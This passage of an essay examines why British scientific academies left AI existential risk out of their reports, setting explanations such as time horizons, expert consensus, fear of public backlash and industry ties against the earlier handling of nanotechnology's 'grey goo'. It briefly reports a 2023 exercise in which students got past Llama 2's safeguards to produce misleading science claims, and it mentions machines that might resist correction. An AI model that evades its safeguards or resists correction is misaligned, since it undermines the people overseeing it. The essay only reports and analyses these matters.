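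One of his reasons in 2023 was that machines can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of the same program can each study something different and pass the results to all the others almost at once, while people have to explain things a sentence at a time. In 2016, Lawrence had concluded from the same difference that machines would be too unlike people to surpass them in every way. He later became less reassured by it. Engelsberg Ideas' *What will remain of us if the machines take over?* quotes a more recent book of his, in which he warns that because machines communicate without human limits, they "could come to dominate our lives".

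## Why the academies set existential risk aside

The Royal Society explained some of the limits of its machine learning report, such as the ten-year horizon, but not why the report doesn't mention existential risk. Readers can only infer the reason by comparing possible explanations with what the academies did. At least six explanations are plausible, and people who distrust technology companies may add industry influence as a seventh.

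| Explanation | What it predicts | Is there a record of the academies giving this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Short policy horizon | The academies take up the subject once AGI seems less than ten years away | Yes, as a general limit on the machine learning project |
| A considered judgement that the risk was remote | Reports give grounds for the judgement | Only a forecast about AGI, without grounds |
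| The expertise of the people appointed | Groups of engineers write about engineering, and groups with other members range more widely | No, this is an inference from the membership |
| The need for consensus and evidence | Academies comment on a speculative danger only when specialists agree about it | Only in a later British Academy policy on statements in general |
| Fear that alarm would harm the field | Academies avoid the subject, or raise it to calm people down | Partly, in remarks about public confidence |
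| A division of labour with university centres | Academies refer readers to the centres' work | No |
| Ties to industry | Reports leave out whatever would embarrass companies | No |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a group that thinks a danger is remote will naturally choose a time horizon that excludes it.

### The ten-year horizon

Council approved a study of the current uses of machine learning and those likely within five to ten years, so a working group that believed AGI was decades away had a simple reason to leave it out.

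But the same group discussed jobs in the 2030s, and an American report from the previous year shows that a report with a short horizon can still address existential risk. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project, plans to reassess AI about every five years for at least a century. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), considered how AI might change a typical North American city over 15 years. The 17 panel members, who included Rodney Brooks, covered eight subjects, such as transport, healthcare and entertainment.

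None of these subjects had much to do with superintelligence. Even so, the panel wrote in its executive summary that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It explained in two sentences that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to soon. It also said that it had left out military uses because it was studying city life, but that they still needed careful attention. The Royal Society could have given a similar explanation about existential risk.

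The Royal Society's working group cited the Stanford report in a footnote on robotics, a few lines below its statement that AGI was "still some time" away, but gave no source for that statement.

The ten years covered by the Society's report end in April 2027, and the sentence has held up so far as a forecast. Hassabis, who had served on the working group, said in September 2026 that AGI was a few years away (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*). If he is right, AGI will arrive soon after that period ends. But the forecast was very hard to get wrong, because "some time" could have meant 12 years or 200.

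The report's account of machine learning has held up much worse. The Society distinguished machine learning from AGI, described it as narrow AI, and listed difficulty in transferring ideas between kinds of problem as one of its limitations. As of late 2026, a single machine learning model can write software, translate between languages and prove new mathematical theorems.

Even if the forecast was correct, it was a weak reason to say nothing. If AGI arrives in 2029, the ten years the report covered will have been most of the time available to prepare.

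### What changed after 2021

Each new project has a later time horizon. A ten-year study that began in 2023 would run until 2033, and by 2023 some leading researchers, including Hinton, were no longer sure that human-level machines were decades away. If the academies left out existential risk because it lay beyond their time horizon, they should have begun to discuss it as forecasts shortened.

The academies did set existential risk aside to some extent. In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Adrian Smith, the Royal Society's president, attended and acknowledged afterwards that senior people in AI, including some of the Society's own fellows, had warned of existential risk that year. He then cautioned that "hype risks distracting" from known problems such as loss of privacy, biased decisions and online misinformation.

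Smith didn't identify which of the fellows' warnings were hype. He contrasted a possible harm with known ones. It is usually easier to decide what to do about a known harm, but that doesn't make it larger, and he gave no reason to think that governments couldn't work on both. He also remarked that the danger might seem to the public to have emerged from obscurity without warning. The Society was partly responsible, because it had heard Bostrom's warning in 2015 and left it out of its main report on the technology two years later.

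The week before the summit, the Society had held a meeting called Science x AI Safety. Ministers, scientists and technology experts identified near-term risks and discussed how likely they were, and their conclusions fed into the talks at Bletchley. In the afternoon, postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to get past the safeguards on Llama 2, a language model made by Meta. Within a few hours they had produced misleading scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19.

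Smith described this as evidence of how easily people could spread false information. It was also a small example of the control problem, since Meta had tried, without full success, to stop its model from doing such things. The organisers had chosen to concentrate on the near term, but their exercise touched on the question the Society had left out in 2017.

The two academies went further in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), where they joined the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences in calling it crucial to "put in place systems to mitigate" both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk. The British Academy and the Royal Society had previously put their names to a sentence that deferred AGI without mentioning any danger.

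The academies' statement calls the longer-term risks of AI important, but it doesn't explain how AI could threaten humanity's existence or how likely that is. It then discusses near-term risks that could "erode trust and hinder adoption" of useful technology.

The timing of the statement fits the horizon explanation, since forecasts became shorter in 2023. But the government also held an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI that year, which is a simpler explanation, because an academy could hardly comment on the summit without mentioning those dangers. The statement therefore can't show whether the academies were responding to the forecasts or to the government.

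The Society's next large report, *Science in the Age of AI* (2024), examined how AI is used in scientific research. Smith had said that the pre-summit meeting would inform the report, so the Society was preparing it with near-term risks in mind. A related meeting with the US National Academy of Sciences led to a joint publication, *An inflection point for scientific research* (2025), which describes AI as the start of a transformative era in science.

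The Royal Society's undated *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers the Society's own work. In it, the Society promises to use AI where it can improve research, speed up discovery and help with major problems in society. Such a statement would not normally discuss extinction. But the choice of subject has mattered throughout this history, because a report on science or data can leave out existential risk without anyone deciding that the risk is small.

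In 2026, some fellows asked the Society to do more. According to *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), 42 fellows and foreign members sent an open letter on 16 September to Paul Nurse, by then the president. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means for humanity and civilisation. Times Higher Education reported their request under the headline *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

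Forty-two people are a small minority of the fellowship, and under the Society's rules they speak only for themselves. But their letter shows that some fellows still disagreed with the institution three years after Bletchley. The mathematicians also wrote directly to the president of their own academy, whereas Rees, Hawking and Price had mostly worked through a university centre and a charity.

### A judgement that the risk was remote

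Perhaps the working group considered the danger and decided it was too remote to include. Several members would probably have agreed. Jennings told MPs that general AI was extremely far off, Boden thought it very unlikely in practice, and Lawrence had published a detailed case against Bostrom's book.

There is no sign that the group reached this judgement together. Donnelly had already used the sentence about AGI a year before the report came out. If the group had debated the question, the report would probably contain at least a short argument.

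Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the Stanford project, by contrast explained how their panel had handled the question. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the panel wanted a sober account from people at the centre of the field and had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. They also argued that people overestimate AI because they generalise from one skill to another, expecting a machine that can drive a car to fold laundry too, even though the two tasks require very different algorithms. In their account, every application needed years of specialised work, and a "general purpose" AI was still science fiction.

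This is a proper argument, and it describes the AI of 2016 well. But it depended on researchers continuing to build a separate system for each task. Within a few years, they were training single language models that could do many tasks, which greatly weakened the main reason for thinking AGI remote. Readers could see this happening because Grosz and Stone had stated their reason, whereas the Royal Society's sentence contained nothing they could check.

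The Stanford panel concluded only that AI was not an imminent threat, and Bostrom had not said that it was. The panel went further in its overview, where it wrote that a race of superhuman robots like those in films was probably not possible. It gave no argument for this, and Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't need to be a robot.

### How the Royal Society handled "grey goo"

The Royal Society had faced a similar problem before. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny robots that could copy themselves. If they ran out of control, they might consume everything around them and leave the world covered in "grey goo".

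The idea reached British newspapers in 2003, after Prince Charles asked questions about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. A scientist on the working group that studied the subject recalled in Physics World that the questions had led to banner headlines about impending doom. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

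According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many workshop participants thought that self-replicating nanoscale robots were probably physically impossible. Some experts were more worried about nanotubes and other very small particles, which might harm people's health in ways that were hard to predict. They wanted more research on these particles and how they behave in the environment.

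Martin Rees, a prominent fellow, took grey goo seriously, though many specialists thought it could never happen. According to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, he wrote in *Our Final Century* that grey goo would not break any known law of physics. Some fellows and AI researchers later disagreed about superintelligence in much the same way.

The academies discussed grey goo in an annex to their final report, published in July 2004. They had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. They concluded that such machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. The working group member in Physics World called the report "a welcome dose of common sense".

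This was also a deferral, but the academies named the fear, asked specialists about it and explained why they were setting it aside. The discussion took up only a few paragraphs in a report that was mostly about other things, so they could assess a danger that sounded like science fiction and still concentrate on the harms they considered more likely.

The government commissioned the nanotechnology study after the headlines about grey goo, so ignoring them would have been strange. The Society, by contrast, started the machine learning project itself and could define the subject as it liked. By the time that project reported, however, MPs had asked the Society's representative directly about machines getting out of control.

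A more important difference is that the academies' 2004 answer would not have worked for AGI. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, whether or not people can build it. The working group also could not have written that no company was interested, because one of its members ran a company that was trying to build AGI. To assess AGI honestly, the group would have had to write something less comfortable, for example that capable people were working towards it and disagreed about when they would reach it and whether it would be safe.

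An academy can more easily discuss a fear that it can put to rest, which may be why one report has an annex on grey goo while the other has only a sentence on AGI. This is an inference from two reports that different people wrote 13 years apart.

### The people the academies appointed

The academies may also have set existential risk aside because they consulted people with the wrong specialism. The machine learning working group had plenty of engineers but no specialist in long-term risk, and its report is strongest on technical problems like robustness, as one would expect.

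The sociologist Galanos would probably have approved of the academies' decision to set existential risk aside. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos studied the public warnings about AI that famous scientists and entrepreneurs gave between 2014 and 2018. Galanos called them "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who were extending their authority to another in which their knowledge was questionable. Galanos traced the influence of their statements on government documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union, found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that policymakers include them.

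Some British evidence fits this account. The Commons committee's report quoted Hawking's warning about highly intelligent machines, and it probably would not have quoted the same words from an unknown physicist. But AI experts also took part in that inquiry, and one of them, Jennings, in effect told MPs not to worry.

Galanos's argument helps to explain why the Royal Society didn't turn to the most famous of its fellows who were worried about AI. An academy elects people for work in their own field and tries to match its advisers to the subject, so it had a good institutional reason to ask Ghahramani rather than Rees about machine learning. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos described a contest between groups that ranged from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians", each trying to make its own story about AI dominant. The academies, with their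 joint review of employment and their interest in data, were clearly nearer to the second group.

This argument wrongly treats AI expertise as one thing. Knowing how to train a neural network helps somebody judge what the next system will do, but it helps less in judging whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction. That question involves decision-making, philosophy and how institutions behave. The people giving warnings were also not all outsiders. Stuart Russell, for example, was an AI researcher, so Galanos's description of Hawking and Musk does not fit him.

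The working group's membership doesn't explain all of its omissions, either. Hassabis and Lawrence both knew the argument about superintelligence, and Boden had advised the existential risk centre at Cambridge, so the group knew enough to write a page on the subject.

A shortage of philosophers explains the British Academy's record even less well than the Royal Society's. The British Academy has many philosophers, so if a shortage had caused the Royal Society's silence on existential risk, the British Academy should have been the first to assess it, but it is not known to have done so either.

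The mathematicians' letter of 2026 raises the question of expertise again. Most mathematicians do not build AI systems, so by Galanos's standard they might be expanding experts too. But they are well placed to judge how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, so their view on the pace of development carries more weight than an astronomer's might have had in 2015. This doesn't make them authorities on whether people can control such systems.

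### Consensus and evidence

An academy can publish only advice that its council will approve and most fellows can accept. A passage about human extinction in the machine learning report might well have divided the Royal Society's Council.

Grey goo fits this explanation. Many of the specialists at the workshop thought the machines were impossible, so the academies could dismiss the fear without offending many people. AI researchers had no such agreement about superintelligence. On average, the most-cited researchers gave Müller and Bostrom an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe. That is too high to dismiss, but low enough that many scientists would feel uncomfortable putting the danger in an official report.

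Opinion remained divided long afterwards. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reported that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggested they were not concerned about it. This partly supports the academies' caution, since presenting the most frightening warnings as established science would have misrepresented the field. The survey doesn't show that the danger is small, because a researcher may worry more about misinformation and still think that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe.

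Disagreement among experts can't fully explain why the academies set existential risk aside, because they often wrote about other subjects on which experts disagreed, such as the number of jobs at risk from automation. They also called existential risk important in 2023, when researchers were still arguing about it.

The lack of evidence may have mattered more than the lack of agreement. Economists who study automation can look at what happened to weavers or bank clerks, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. A scientific academy that prides itself on evidence will find it easier to write about how automation affects jobs.

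But by 2017 there was some evidence to discuss, such as Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption and Amodei and colleagues' work on accidents. The Society could have reported this work without endorsing any prediction about superintelligence. Its need for evidence explains why it might have kept a discussion of extinction short, but not why it left out the technical research.

### Fear of a backlash

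The Royal Society openly worried that the public might turn against machine learning. In its 2017 report, it wrote that making sure everyone shared in the benefits would help to avoid "a potentially substantial backlash". It also wanted researchers to address public concerns while the field was still young, to manage risks and secure the benefits.

British scientists had reasons to be nervous. Many of them remembered the argument over genetically modified crops, which Jennings mentioned to MPs. Confidence in AI had also collapsed before. A timeline in the 2017 report describes the Lighthill report of 1973, a review for the UK Science Research Council, which found that no part of the field had produced the major results its researchers had promised. Funding fell afterwards. The collapse came from disappointment rather than fear, but it would have taught researchers that they could lose support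 quickly.

The Stanford panel was more explicit about the danger of alarm. It warned that approaching AI mainly with "fear and suspicion" would slow its development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on safety. It also said that poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation could be a "tragic mistake".

The claim about safety would give even somebody who worried about superintelligence a reason to keep quiet, because researchers who have to hide their work can't easily check one another's mistakes. But the panel offered no example of fear having this effect in AI, and the Society's own study of AI stories gave some support to the opposite view by describing how fear had made the nuclear industry more careful. If the danger is real, slower development might also help by giving people more time to work on control.

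Concern for public confidence appears in the academies' work more consistently than any other motive. The Society chose research topics for its 2017 report partly to maintain that confidence, and in 2018 it called for more varied portrayals of AI to secure it. When the academies finally named existential risk in 2023, they stressed near-term harms partly because these could erode trust. Jennings spoke of bringing "realism" to a discussion that some MPs and scientists had made frightening.

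All of this is good evidence that the academies cared about confidence, but not that they left out existential risk for that reason. The Society printed the worries raised in its public dialogue about lost jobs and impersonal services, and it let Stiglitz warn a lecture audience about a new kind of fascism. If it had mainly been trying to avoid alarm, it would have been more careful with both.

Fear of a backlash is also hard to test as an explanation because it could lead to opposite behaviour. When newspapers ran many stories about grey goo in 2004, the academies tried to calm people by explaining why it was unlikely. The Society did not discuss whether killer robots were possible when they were widely covered in 2017. If fear of a backlash was the motive both times, something else must explain why the Society spoke up in 2004 but not in 2017.

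### Leaving it to the universities

By 2015, Oxford and Cambridge both had centres for the study of existential risk. It would have been reasonable for the academies to leave the subject to those centres and work on questions nobody else was answering. The Royal Society had used the same reasoning when it gave less attention to robotics, drones and employment because other bodies were working on them.

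Existential risk was not on that published list, though. If the Society had meant to divide up the work, it could easily have added the subject to the list or told readers of the final report where to find the research. The report mentions AGI but doesn't refer readers to the research at Oxford or Cambridge.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, described a wider version of the same split in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They observed that debate about AI had divided into two camps. One studied immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, while the other studied less certain ones, such as machines far more capable than people. Each camp tended to treat the other's subject as unrelated to its own.

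"Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" argues that the divide between the near-term and long-term camps is a mistake. Research priorities, policies and working relationships set up for present problems can affect what happens much later, so anyone worried about the long term should care about them. People who work on present problems could in turn learn from the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

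The Royal Society's advice to leave machine learning to each sector's regulator illustrates their first point. A government that followed this advice might have no regulator for AGI when AGI arrived, so a decision about the next ten years would have made the decade after that more difficult.

Seth Baum, who directs a small American institute that studies global catastrophes, had already noticed that the two camps were often hostile. Baum (2016) pointed out that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. Kate Crawford, for example, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Two years later she gave one of the "You and AI" lectures. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and hoped that their shared interest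 in AI could reconcile them.

Crawford's remark, and Smith's similar one in 2023, suggest that part of the near-term camp thought long-term risk was a waste of attention. This seems to describe the atmosphere in which the academies worked better than a friendly division of labour does, since people who divide up work usually think both halves are worth doing.

Cave also worked with the Society on its study of AI stories, and the organisers of one of its workshops invited Price and Russell. These friendly contacts make it likely that staff at the Society assumed someone competent was working on the long-term questions, which may have made it easier to leave them out. But the university centres could not simply take an academy's place, because ministers relied partly on the national academies for advice about AI.

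### Ties to industry

Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in keeping talk of extinction out of official reports. By the time the Society's report came out, four members of its working group held posts at large technology companies, and DeepMind supported the Society's lectures the following year. If corporate influence explains why the academies set existential risk aside, we would expect them to have avoided anything else that might embarrass those companies.

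DeepMind's founders took AGI more seriously than almost anybody else in the group did, and they had said in public that people should think hard about its safety. If Hassabis had dominated the working group, the report might well have contained more about AGI rather than less.

Some critics now believe that AI companies encourage talk of extinction. The science writer Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed this story on the public. A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could impress investors. If Ball is right, the academies' silence might even be a sign of independence from industry.

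The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse seem to have anticipated this objection, since they stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies, so they were probably not promoting a product. The companies' claims could still have influenced them, but they had also seen what AI could do in their own subject.

A more careful version of the industry explanation is that companies want to be associated with the power of AGI but not with rules for controlling it. If so, they would have preferred a report that described AGI as exciting and left out the danger. The 2017 report does leave out the danger, but it also doesn't publicize AGI or mention DeepMind's plans to build it.

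The Stanford panel had similar ties. It included people from Microsoft Research and from X, a research company owned by Google's parent, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had designed the project. But the panel addressed the subject, telling readers that there was no imminent threat. That would have suited a company better than silence, which leaves readers with whatever they have picked up from newspapers.

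The academies chose subjects that were uncomfortable for companies. People can blame particular firms for privacy violations, bias and misinformation, and regulators can fine firms for some of these harms. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the King met leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026 to discuss keeping AI under human control. He warned them of "existential dangers", and they made no commitments. A company may find it easier to hear such a warning than to answer a regulator's questions about its use of personal data.
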